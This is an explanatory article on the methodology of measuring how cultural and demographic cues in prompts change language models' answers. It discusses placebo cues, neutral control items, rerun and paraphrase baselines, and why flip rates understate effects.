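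In another test, Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether each model's accuracy with each country correlated with its accuracy with the matching name, food or kinship term. The main text gives correlations from 0 to 0.57, most of them below 0.15. The full results in the appendix contain 42 correlations on MMLU and ETHICS, 21 of them negative, with a minimum of −0.49. (GPT-4's correlations on MMLU are missing, because its accuracy hardly varied.) With 30 cues, a correlation has about a 5 per cent probability of falling outside ±0.36 by chance, so one would expect about two of the 42 to do so, and two did. Both were between countries and foods, but one was positive, for Llama on MMLU, and the other negative, for GPT-4 on ETHICS.

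A strong positive correlation would have meant that a model was reliably worse at science when it answered as a person from certain countries, whether the prompt named the country or a dish. That would be a real bias, but there is little sign of it here. Naming a country and naming its food should have the same effect on questions about etiquette, but these correlations can't show whether they do.

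A few badly written items could also have caused the variation, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared the models item by item. Some items were stable for both models in a pair, but among the rest, an item that was unstable for one model was often stable for the other. Ambiguous items are therefore unlikely to explain all of the variation. This pattern is also what one would expect if answers change mainly when two options have close scores, since different items will have close scores in different models.

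GPT-4 had the lowest overall variation except on ETHICS, and Mukherjee and colleagues considered its results the closest to their prediction. Its answer format, an option with no explanation, probably does not account alone for its being steadier than Llama and Mistral, because GPT-3.5 used the same format and varied much more.

The prediction also requires large variation when cultural cues are paired with culturally sensitive items. Low variation alone isn't enough, because a model that ignored every cue would be perfectly stable. GPT-4's average score stayed below 0.8 for every combination of cue type and dataset, while the imaginary etiquette item above would score 4. Perhaps the 30 countries agree on most of the EtiCor items, in which case even a well-informed model would have a low average. We can't tell from the scores, so GPT-4's results are better evidence of stability than of cultural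 conditioning.

### Groovy, Java and the stolen roses

Some of the written explanations show how an irrelevant cue can change the answer. In one ETHICS item, someone says they admired a neighbour's prized roses and picked them. When the prompt asked how a learner of Groovy, a programming language, might respond, Llama's explanation was that the statement was grammatical, and its answer was "acceptable". When the prompt named Java instead, the explanation was that the statement was a moral issue, and the answer was "non-acceptable".

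The Groovy reply is hard to classify as meaningless noise. Its explanation seems to start from the association between programming languages and grammar, even though that has no bearing on stolen roses. But Java has a grammar too, and it led to a different answer. A single pair of replies also can't show whether Groovy would have the same effect with another wording.

The cultural cues caused a similar problem on a question about where most immigrants to the United States since 1980 have come from. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Llama and Mistral gave answers based on the culture named in the prompt. These changes depended on the cultural meaning of the cue, though a simple reading of the experiment would count them as noise because the correct answer is the same for everyone. A high flip rate for cultural cues on neutral items can therefore mean either perturbation noise or cultural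 conditioning where the model should have ignored culture. Placebo cues on neutral items don't have this ambiguity.

In a sample of 20 replies, Llama consistently opened by stating its persona, with phrases such as "Hola! As a person from Argentina". Given a Jamaican persona and a question about the complement of a DNA sequence, it replied in imitation Jamaican Patois and chose the wrong option. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that these openings made Llama's answers less stable, which is plausible, since an early change in wording can alter the rest of a reply. But the openings can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral chose the same wrong option while replying to the DNA question in standard English, and its answers on MMLU also varied a great deal with cultural cues.

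Mistral behaved differently. It answered directly for the United States and Canada, but for Cuba, Papua New Guinea and Jamaica it tended not to take on the persona and often described itself as an AI language model. If its answers differed between these groups of countries, the cause might be how its developers trained it to handle personas rather than what it has learned about Cuban or Jamaican culture.

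### Problems with the cues

Mukherjee and colleagues define a placebo as a prompt that should have the same form as a cultural cue. But their country prompts address the model directly, such as "You are from Japan", while all the other prompts describe somebody else, and most ask how that person would solve the task. A difference between countries and house numbers could therefore come from the change from second to third person. The comparison of India with biryani has the same flaw. Comparing foods with house numbers is better because both sets of prompts are in the third person.

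Some of the cultural cues are doubtful. The Japanese word for "wife" in the list is "Qi", which is Chinese, and the German personal name is Chiara, which is Italian. The kinship terms for the United States, Canada and Australia are "spouse", "partner" and "life partner", and it's hard to see how a model could use those terms to tell the three countries apart.

Neutral cues are generally hard to choose, and not all of the placebo cues here are neutral. The house numbers include 666 and 911. Of the 30 "planets", 22 are asteroids or dwarf planets and one is Earth. Diseases are a more serious problem, because several affect how people think. If a prompt asks how someone with Alzheimer's would solve a chemistry problem, a wrong answer may be reasonable role-play. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that diseases and hobbies have some connection with regions, but still include them in the placebo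 average.

These flaws mostly bias the experiment towards finding that cultural and placebo cues have similar effects, because a bad cultural cue weakens the treatment and a meaningful placebo increases the control's effect. One or two bad names out of 30 would hardly matter, but diseases make up a fifth of the placebo cues and were among the most disruptive for both Llama and Mistral. Comparing only foods and house numbers would have been a fairer test.

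### A narrower claim in the published version

In the abstract of their June 2024 preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues doubted that cultural prompting was a robust way to detect bias or to align models with a culture. They also concluded that most language models weren't ready for culture-specific applications that rely on prompts alone, and recommended further training or processing of the outputs.

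The experiment can't support the claim about alignment. Testing that claim would require comparing the prompted answers with those of real people from each culture, but the reported analyses mainly measure how much answers vary and how accurate they are on the supposedly neutral items. A prompt can make answers much noisier and still bring a model's average answer closer to that of the population it names. A reanalysis would give only a rough test, because EtiCor has correct answers only by continent and CALI has them only for the United States and India.

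In the abstract of the version published that November, Mukherjee and colleagues no longer question cultural prompting as a way to align models. They question only its use for detecting bias in models "not sufficiently stable with respect to arbitrary prompting cues". Their evidence supports this narrower claim much better. Cultural prompting might still work in a stable model, but a researcher can find out whether a model is stable only by testing it with arbitrary cues. The abstract also adds the finding that a non-trivial share of the items in some supposedly neutral datasets were culturally sensitive.

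### Neutral items as a second control

The problem with neutral items was clearest in ETHICS. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at the items on which GPT-4 varied most and found long posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. In one, an 18-year-old who contributes to the household bills refuses to clean the house. In another, someone tells visiting in-laws to leave if they feel unsafe with a pistol in the house. People in different countries could reasonably disagree about both. If GPT-4's answers depended on the country in the prompt, that might be the cultural conditioning the experiment was meant to detect, but it would count as a failure under this design.

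The short statements in ETHICS are probably safer. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a check in which ten online workers in India relabelled each short example in the test set. Their majority judgement matched the American label 93.9 per cent of the time, and the paper attributes many of the disagreements to idioms and misunderstandings. The result is encouraging, but the check covers only two countries, and all the workers spoke English. At the same rate of disagreement, about three items in a sample of 50 would be open to dispute.

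Exam questions can be a better source if the researcher chooses the subjects carefully. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three people judged each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if half or more of them thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Overall, 28 per cent of the questions were sensitive, with 68 per cent in the humanities but only about 3 per cent in science and mathematics (30 out of 950 in the paper's text, 23 in its table). Mukherjee and colleagues avoided most of the problem by choosing science questions, although the item about immigration looks more like geography than any of the subjects they name.

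Singh and colleagues have released the questions with their labels, so a researcher can now draw neutral items from those marked culturally agnostic. Their definition is stricter than a placebo experiment needs, because it excludes questions that require cultural knowledge even when the correct answer is the same in every country, such as questions about American history. Still, leaving these questions out removes one more explanation for a changed answer, since a model playing a Kenyan or a Mongolian might portray that person as not knowing the answer.

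Automatic screening is cheaper but less precise. *MuBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, used GPT-4o to flag culturally sensitive items and removed everything it flagged. Human experts flagged far fewer items, though they were much more likely to object to items GPT-4o had flagged than to items it had passed. Overly strict screening does little harm to a control set, because science questions are plentiful.

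With both controls in place, a researcher has four flip rates: cultural cues ($C$) and placebo cues ($P$), each on sensitive and on neutral items. The quantity of interest is

$$(C_{\text{sensitive}}-P_{\text{sensitive}})-(C_{\text{neutral}}-P_{\text{neutral}}).$$

Suppose that cultural cues change 30 per cent of etiquette answers and 12 per cent of chemistry answers, while placebo cues change 22 and 9 per cent. The gap between cultural and placebo cues is then eight percentage points on etiquette and three on chemistry. The five-point difference between those gaps could be due to the cultural meaning of the cues.

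Even those five points may not reflect the cue's cultural meaning. A model usually favors its preferred answer more strongly on a chemistry question than on an etiquette question, so any cue will flip fewer chemistry answers. A cultural cue that was more disruptive than the placebo would therefore produce a larger gap on etiquette than on chemistry, even if its cultural meaning had no effect. To rule this out, the researcher needs neutral items whose answers change as easily as those of the sensitive ones. The researcher can look for them by rewording the uncued prompts and measuring how often the answers change.

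## What makes a control cue neutral

It is hard to write a placebo cue that has the same form as a cultural cue but no bearing on the answer. The closest substitutes for "Japan" in a prompt are other place names, but nearly all of those mean something, and a meaningless string doesn't resemble anything a person would normally write. Researchers have tried several kinds of control, all of which fall somewhat short on similarity or neutrality.

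### The same form, without the relevance

To match the cultural cue in form, the placebo needs the same sentence frame and position in the prompt. It should also be about as long and as familiar. "You live in Japan" and "You live in Flat 12" match better than the country and house-number prompts in the 2024 experiment, because both address the model directly and end with a place.

Length here means tokens rather than letters. A well-known country name may be a single token, while an invented name with the same number of letters may be three or four. Even carefully matched cues will differ somewhat in familiarity, since "in Japan" appears far more often in training data than "in Flat 12".

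A cue can be irrelevant to one item but relevant to another. Diabetes has nothing to do with whether guests should take off their shoes, but a person with diabetes might know more than most about insulin. Likewise, a planet is a reasonable placebo for questions about etiquette but not for questions about astronomy. Researchers therefore have to check cues against their own items and can't simply reuse a list of "neutral" cues from another study.

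House numbers look like safer control cues. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study in which researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries. The models' answers about house numbers were similar across countries, unlike their answers about currency. Eighty people from 16 world regions also ranked nine topics by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and put house numbers near the bottom. So a house number generally carries little information about where someone lives.

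Some numbers can still have cultural associations. In Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese and Korean, a word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and many Chinese speakers consider eight lucky. The number 44, one of the house numbers in the 2024 experiment, would hardly affect answers to a chemistry question, but it might affect answers to a survey question about whether fate or effort decides how a life turns out. People from each culture in the experiment can point out the obvious associations but won't catch every one, which is one reason not to rely on a single number.

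### What each control removes

The table lists the main kinds of control. Comparing the cultural cue with each one removes a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Example | What the comparison removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | The question alone | The model's default answer | Persona, added words and nationality |
| Generic persona | "You are an average person" | The effect of having any persona | The effect of adding a detail to it |
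| Matched irrelevant attribute | "You live in Flat 12" | The effect of adding a detail in that position | The effect of naming any country |
| Unrelated prose | A passage about the sea | The effect of a longer prompt | Sentence frame and voice |
| Invented country | "You live in Drethia" | The effect of naming any country | Whatever the name's sound suggests |
| Nonsense string | "You live in xqvtl" | The effect of extra tokens | Disruption from text unlike ordinary language |

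Researchers sometimes call the condition with no cue a placebo. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) studied conversations in which models gave advice to simulated people with detailed psychological profiles. Its "placebo control" was the same prompt without the profile and the instruction to enact it, which shortened the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters. The biographical details stayed identical, so the comparison can show whether the deleted text had an effect. But it can't show whether any effect came from the profile's content or from making the prompt roughly 4,500 characters longer.

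A prompt without a cue can also contain words that affect the model's answers. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, the direct and role-play prompts both begin by telling the model it is taking part in a cultural values evaluation. That opening might act as a cultural cue even when the prompt names no country. Only the role-play prompt tells the model to avoid stereotypes, so that instruction could explain part of any difference between the two.

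A generic persona is a better baseline when the cultural prompt also has a persona. Abels and colleagues included a condition that told the model to answer as a human respondent, without naming a country, and kept the rest of the prompt structure the same. Comparing the cultural prompt with this condition removes the effect of asking for a human answer. It doesn't show what would happen if an irrelevant detail took the country's place, which a matched attribute tests.

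### One irrelevant word in the same position

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a matched control of this kind in their demographic study, *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*. They took test items that already mentioned one characteristic, such as gender, and added another, such as race, without changing the correct answer. In one multiple-choice item, a college counsellor advises a man and a woman, and the model has to say which of them wants to study a science. In the demographic version, they are "an Asian man and an Asian woman".

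Zhang and colleagues replaced "White" or "Black" with "standing" to test whether any added word would have the same effect. They measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false positives against missed cases. The table shows the results for the five models they tested this way.

| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.0647 | +0.1741 | −0.0197 |
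| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.0344 | +0.1184 | −0.0059 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.0159 | +0.2012 | −0.0362 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.0109 | +0.0155 | +0.0218 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.0023 | +0.0006 | +0.0007 |
| Mean | +0.0247 | +0.1020 | −0.0079 |

Subtracting the mean for "standing" leaves +0.0326 for "White" and +0.1098 for "Black". Zhang and colleagues conclude that, within this limited control, merely inserting a word doesn't explain the racial effects.

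The evidence is much stronger for "Black" than for "White". "Black" had a far larger effect than "standing" in both DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini. But "standing" moved GPT-5-mini's score more than twice as far as "White" did, in the opposite direction, and it moved Qwen3-235B's score further than either racial term. The mean shift for "standing" is close to zero partly because positive and negative shifts cancel. Ignoring sign, the average shift is 0.017 for "standing", 0.026 for "White" and 0.102 for "Black". The signed mean is the right measure of whether a word moves scores in a consistent direction, but the unsigned averages are more relevant to whether "White" affects scores more than an arbitrary word does, and the margin between "White" and "standing" on that measure is small.

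"Standing" also isn't perfectly neutral. Another item in the benchmark begins with a man and a woman walking in the park, so describing the man as "standing" would contradict the scene. To prevent such contradictions in their demographic items, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to reject implausible descriptions, such as "child female employee", and then had experts audit a tenth of the remaining items. Placebo versions need the same check. Even when "standing" fits the scene, "a standing woman" is a less common phrase than "a Black woman".

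### A passage about ocean currents

A one-word placebo is not a useful control for a persona several paragraphs long. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) needed a control for long texts in *The Quine Test* because they were testing whether a model's description of itself could make another model share its preferences. They asked ten models to choose between two short options on 110 items, only 11 of which concerned culture. Their placebo was 529 words of explanatory prose about ocean currents.

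Each score measures how closely a model's answers matched those it gave under a generic assistant prompt, with 1 meaning identical distributions of answers. Running the generic prompt again scored 0.979 on average. A passage about the ocean scored 0.954, another passage of similar length about everyday scenes scored 0.943, and the model's self-description scored 0.918.

Compared with a rerun, the self-description lowered the score by 0.061, while the unrelated passages lowered it by 0.025 and 0.036. Without a placebo, a researcher might attribute the whole 0.061 to the description's content, even though irrelevant prose produced a change roughly half as large.

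Even the ocean passage's apparent effect of 0.025 may come mostly from removing the generic assistant prompt. Babu and colleagues replaced that prompt with each text, and removing it without adding anything lowered the score by 0.019, to 0.960. The comparison between the passage and the self-description is still fair, because both replaced the same prompt. But to measure the effect of adding a passage, a researcher should leave the original prompt in place.

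The choice of passage also affected the conclusion. The self-description lowered similarity by 0.037 more than the ocean passage did, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.011 to 0.068. It lowered similarity by 0.022 more than the everyday scenes did, but that interval ran from a drop of 0.054 to a rise of 0.006. The effect of the self-description would therefore look clear if the ocean passage were the only placebo, but uncertain if the everyday scenes were.

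Babu and colleagues kept opinions and values out of both passages and screened them against the vocabulary of the test items, a simple precaution other researchers could copy. They acknowledge that matching the length leaves other differences. A self-description is in the first person and often contains instructions, unlike an encyclopaedic passage. A closer placebo for a long cultural persona would be a biography of the same length and voice, filled with details irrelevant to the questions.

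A placebo list also needs the same layout as the cultural list, because a different layout could itself create a difference in the results. In another part of the experiment, Babu and colleagues showed models a list of choices that a different model had made, always with the chosen option first. The models then picked the first option on new questions 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent under the generic prompt. Randomising the order within the list brought the rate back to about 51 per cent.

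### Invented countries

An invented country fits the template of a cultural prompt almost perfectly, and the model should have no facts about it. But its name may still suggest a real place. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this while studying geopolitical bias in small open models. Their items described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They reran the test with eight invented names. Four were meant to sound Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic, and the other four (Terluna, Voskara, Drethia and Melvoni) had no intended origin.

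Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which strongly favoured the real China, rated Zhaodong highest of the eight and Bretherland lowest. Zhaodong scored +0.88 in log-odds, or odds of about 2.4 to 1 in its favour, while Bretherland scored −1.03, or about 2.8 to 1 against. The French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral, but its scores are less reliable because it gave so little probability to either permitted answer in English.

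Bladon and Bent take this as evidence that the bias follows the identity a name suggests, even when the model knows nothing about the country. Zhaodong is weaker evidence than it looks, because a real city in north-eastern China has that name. Either way, Zhaodong would be a bad placebo for China. The four names without an intended origin are better candidates, but a researcher should first search for each one and ask people, or the model itself, where it sounds like it comes from.

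Even an invented country name that suggests no real place implies that the person is foreign, so whether it is a suitable control depends on the question. Suppose "Flat 12" changes 12 per cent of answers, "Drethia" 18 per cent and "Japan" 20 per cent. Compared with the flat, Japan seems to have an effect of eight percentage points. Six of those points also appear with Drethia, so they may come from naming any foreign country, which would leave only two for Japan itself. A researcher would need both controls to make that distinction.

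### Nonsense strings

A nonsense cue avoids the problem of meaning but creates a different one. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used nonsense as a control in a study of creativity, which asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for unusual uses of everyday objects, sometimes with a persona. For the control, the study replaced the content words of existing personas with made-up ones, keeping their length and grammar.

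The model's answers were valid 98.4 per cent of the time without a persona, 99.3 per cent with randomly chosen real personas, and 69.3 per cent with gibberish personas. Made-up words leaked into the answers, as in "shield from nasnorn rain". Moon and colleagues deleted these words before scoring, because unfamiliar words make answers look more varied than they are. The deletion may have caused some of the invalid answers, since it reduced one suggestion, "press flowai glurt sheevu", to "press".

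Deleting the words didn't make the control behave like ordinary noise. On a measure of how much the remaining valid answers differed in meaning, the model scored 1.42 without a persona, 1.54 with random personas and 3.14 with gibberish. Even personas that Moon and colleagues had evolved to be as different from one another as possible scored only 2.53. If a researcher treated the gibberish score as the noise level and subtracted it from the scores for real personas, their effect would come out negative.

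In a multiple-choice survey, made-up words in the prompt can't leak into a single-letter answer, but they could still lead the model to refuse, ask what the words mean or ignore the required format. A researcher who counts those replies as changed answers will overstate the noise. Like the slashes and other filler tokens that alter a model's performance, nonsense can show how a model reacts to strange input, but its effect is a poor estimate of the effect of a normal but irrelevant phrase.

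### Comparing a cue with many placebos

No cue is inert. A house number might suggest a long street, a favourite colour might suggest a personality, and any detail might lead the model to imagine a particular person. The method doesn't require an inert cue because it uses a collection of cues to measure how much answers change when the added detail is irrelevant. The cultural cue's effect then has to stand out from those of the whole collection.

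In a study described by Babu and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared 162 personas with 30 generic control personas, all paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", and found more variation among the 162. The paraphrases control for differences in wording, but not for the effect of giving the model a different role, because it is already a helpful assistant by default. Personas with irrelevant attributes control for both wording and the change of role.

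Suppose a researcher tests "You live in Japan" and 19 placebo cues on the same items, and measures how many answers each cue changes from the uncued answers. The placebo flip rates, in per cent and in order, are

9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 21.

Japan changes 17 per cent. The average placebo changes about 13.5 per cent, so Japan looks somewhat special. But three of the 19 placebos change at least as many answers. If Japan's meaning had no effect, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and the probability of a result at least this high would be

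$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+K} = \frac{1+3}{1+19} = 0.20,$$

where $K$ is the number of placebo cues and $b$ is the number that do at least as much as the cultural cue. A result this weak gives little reason to credit Japan's meaning. If Japan had changed 24 per cent, no placebo would have matched it, and $p$ would be 0.05.

With only one placebo, the result would depend heavily on which one the researcher chose. Sixteen of the 19 changed fewer answers than Japan, so a random choice would make Japan look more powerful about 84 per cent of the time. The apparent gap could be anything from eight points in Japan's favour to four points against it. Testing more items would only measure the difference between Japan and that one placebo more precisely. With a single placebo, $p$ can't fall below 0.5, however many items there are.

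The calculation assumes that, apart from its meaning, the cultural cue is like another draw from the placebos. Nineteen house numbers would be a bad set because they differ only in their digits. Each might change between 11 and 13 per cent of answers, and a country could then stand out simply because it isn't a number. Including diseases would cause the opposite problem by widening the range.

A better set would draw on several kinds of irrelevant detail, such as flat numbers, bus routes, favourite colours and the day of the week someone was born. The last would need replacing in Ghana, where many people are named after the day they were born. The researcher should choose the placebos before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to decide later that the most disruptive one wasn't neutral. If cues of the same kind have similar effects, four kinds with five cues each provide much less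 information than 20 independent placebos, so the researcher should compare the cultural cue with the average for each kind as well as with the individual cues.

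## How often answers change anyway: reruns and paraphrases

Placebo cues show how much an irrelevant detail changes a model's answers. Researchers can also measure how much the answers change when they rerun or reword the prompt without adding any detail. The most careful work on these comparisons comes from medicine, where researchers change a demographic cue, such as a patient's gender or race, and see whether the model's advice changes. The same method works for cultural cues, but the percentages from medicine don't carry over because they depend on the model, the questions and the settings.

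### What reruns and rewordings measure

To estimate the rerun floor, a researcher runs the same prompt several times and calculates the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Suppose a model answers an item ten times, with seven "agree" and three "disagree". Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so the estimated floor for that item is 47 per cent. A model that answers "agree" with probability $p$ and otherwise "disagree" has a floor of $2p(1-p)$, which is zero if the answer never varies and 50 per cent if both answers are equally likely.

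The floor covers random sampling and rounding differences, but not the repeatable effects of irrelevant words such as a house number.

At temperatures above zero, the paraphrase baseline includes variation between runs as well as the effect of rewording, because the original prompt and its paraphrase run separately. But a cultural cue might change more answers than a paraphrase does simply because it adds a persona or a new detail to the prompt, and only a placebo cue can rule that out.

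Rewording a prompt can change the answers much more than rerunning it. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests how well models track changes in survey answers over time, reports both effects for Llama 3.3 70B. On repeated runs, 90.5 per cent of the model's predictions matched the first run exactly, and the average distance between predictions was 0.0026. Two rewordings of the instruction moved the predictions by 0.060 and 0.069 on average, more than 20 times as far. One rewording asked for the results of a nationally representative survey and the other for the answers of 100 adults, so they weren't perfect paraphrases. Even so, rerunning the prompt alone would have made the predictions look much more stable than they were.

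Rewording sometimes matters less. Abels and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer in line with a persona and found only a modest effect on the average error against human survey responses. Individual answers may still have flipped often, since changes can cancel out in an average. Researchers have to measure the baseline on their own task.

### Rerunning a clinical agent

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the rerun floor of a simulated clinical agent, a model that takes a patient's case through several steps from triage to prescribing. They ran each of 16 fictional cases ten times with the same patient description, scored six yes-or-no decisions per run, and compared every pair of runs of the same case on each decision. On their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decisions differed in 374 of the 4,320 comparisons,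 or 8.7 per cent.

The floor varied a lot between decisions. Only 2.2 per cent of pairs disagreed about moving the patient to intensive care, but 17.9 per cent disagreed about whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, and this vagueness may explain some of the disagreement. Many items in values surveys are at least as vague.

Even the figures for each decision hide most of the variation. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed. In the other 21, about 40 per cent of pairs of runs disagreed. The average floor of 8.7 per cent therefore describes hardly any single item, and a cultural study with a few more contested items could have a much higher floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues' earlier estimate, based on four cases, was 13.6 per cent.

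Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 per cent for Qwen3 4B to 23.7 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. Both are small models, so size did not predict the floor. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may explain part of the difference. At temperature zero, three of the four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answers on every rerun, and Phi-3 Mini's floor fell to 2.7 per cent. For a model on a commercial server, answers still differed in 2.3 per cent of pairs. Taking the majority of five answers removed only 39 per cent of the main model's floor, because the majority can easily change between reruns when the model's answers to an item are almost evenly split.

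A researcher could easily mistake variation between reruns for bias. In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed 5.

The rerun was also flawed. The model had declined one step of the original prompt, so the researchers had sent that step again with a note explaining that the cases were fictional. As a result, the original prompt differed in wording from every prompt they compared it with, including the supposedly identical rerun. They drew no conclusion about bias. A cultural study could have the same problem if a model refused to answer as one nationality and the researcher reworded only that prompt.

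### A pain audit that used the floor

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used the rerun floor in a much larger demographic study. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with reasoning on or off. The models rated patients' pain and decided on opioids, while the patient's race and sex varied. On 50 cases written by a clinician, answers changed slightly more often when the patient's identity changed than on a rerun, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2. Across the whole study, none of the 1,386 average differences between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

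Their results also show that the rerun and the cue comparison have to use random seeds in the same way. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random draws. Young and Matthews gave each pair of patients the same seed, which makes the comparison more precise because both answers share the same randomness. But a rerun floor has to come from different seeds. When the prompts stated race and sex, changing the patient's identity on the same seed changed 5.2 per cent of the pain ratings from Ministral 3, a small open model, while rerunning the prompt on a new seed changed 35.4 per cent.

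Taken at face value, those figures would mean that changing the patient made the ratings more stable. When Young and Matthews changed the seed as well as the patient, 34.5 per cent of the ratings changed, which is almost exactly the floor.

Young and Matthews used only one wording of each prompt, so their study has no paraphrase baseline. Reruns alone can't show whether a result depends on the particular wording or name chosen. When names were the only sign of race, Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's on a 0-to-10 scale, but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. These differences are tiny, and Young and Matthews didn't test them formally. But if Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, they might have reported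 a racial pattern, however many reruns they did.

### Matching a paraphrase to a cue

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used paraphrasing as a baseline for measuring how a patient's gender affects a model's answers. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding any where gender mattered to the answer. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and rewording one sentence changed 14.1 per cent, a difference well within chance. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 per cent. That difference was statistically significant, so gender seems to have had some effect of its own on the larger model, but a much smaller one than 7.4 per cent would suggest.

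This comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the cue does. Yang and colleagues varied the amount of rewording in questions to Llama 3.1 8B about what a patient should do next. When they raised the share of reworded tokens from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. A heavy edit would therefore look meaningful when compared with a light paraphrase, and a heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of changing a single word.

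To match the paraphrases to the gender swaps, they first measured the share of tokens the swap had changed in each text. They then had GPT-5.2 reword the same share of the original text, checked the result, and tried up to 50 times to get within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, they kept the closest one that didn't change too much. In one 58-token text, the swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

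The method works best for small edits. In the main experiment, 196 of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits were within the tolerance. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the text, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within it, and the other 153 changed the text too little. These results are encouraging for cultural prompts that only add "from Japan", but not for personas several paragraphs long.

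The main experiment repeated part of an earlier study in which two Llama models answered three triage questions about 100 patients. It compared paraphrases with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Measuring the change in five ways gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, neither the gender edits nor the uncertain phrases had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. Colourful language did in five tests, all on the smaller model. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with paraphrases.

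Edits exceeded the rerun baseline much more often than the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with reruns for each question and model, 24 comparisons in all. In 14 of them, the edit changed answers significantly more than a rerun did, but 12 of those 14 effects did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

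They also replicated a study of racial bias in pain treatment, using GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Of 28 comparisons between groups of patients, five showed a significant demographic effect, and in four of those five a matched paraphrase had a significant effect too. The replication shows that rewording moved GPT-2's answers in a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that race had no effect. The paraphrase had a significant effect in 18 of all 28 comparisons, so about three of any five would have had one by chance. The demographic effect could also be larger than the paraphrase effect even where both were significant.

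Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. They also found clear gender bias when two Qwen3 models classified the subjects of 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet the swap changed only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because the models usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so a small shift didn't change the answer.

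### Why flip rates hide effects

Flip rates understate effects even when a model is unsure of its answer. Suppose a model answers "agree" with probability $p$ under one cue and $q$ under another, and the researcher runs each prompt once. The answers differ if only one of them is "agree", which happens with probability

$$F = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq.$$

The rerun floors for the two prompts are $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$, and their average is $p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves

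$$F - \text{average floor} = p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p-q)^2.$$

So the flip rate exceeds the average floor by only the square of the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the same result for demographic cues. If a cue raises the probability of "agree" by ten percentage points, the flip rate is only one point above the average floor, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The signed difference, which is the share of "agree" answers with the cue minus the share without it, is the full ten points.

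| "Agree" under each cue (%) | Average rerun floor (%) | Flip rate (%) | Excess (points) | Signed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 60 | 49 | 50 | 1 | +10 |
| 50 and 80 | 41 | 50 | 9 | +30 |
| 70 and 80 | 37 | 38 | 1 | +10 |
| 90 and 70 | 30 | 34 | 4 | −20 |

The top two rows both have a flip rate of 50 per cent, although one effect is three times as large as the other. If a model is evenly split under one cue, the flip rate is 50 per cent whatever the other cue does. This is a serious problem for values surveys of divided populations.

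The result also depends on measuring the floor under both cues. In the third row, the floor is 42 per cent under the first cue and 32 per cent under the second. A researcher who measured only the first would find a flip rate four points below the floor and might conclude that the cue had no effect.

Many survey items have more than two options. If option $k$ has probability $p_k$ under one cue and $q_k$ under the other, the excess is

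$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

Moving ten points from one option to another adds one point, while spreading them evenly over four other options adds only about 0.6.

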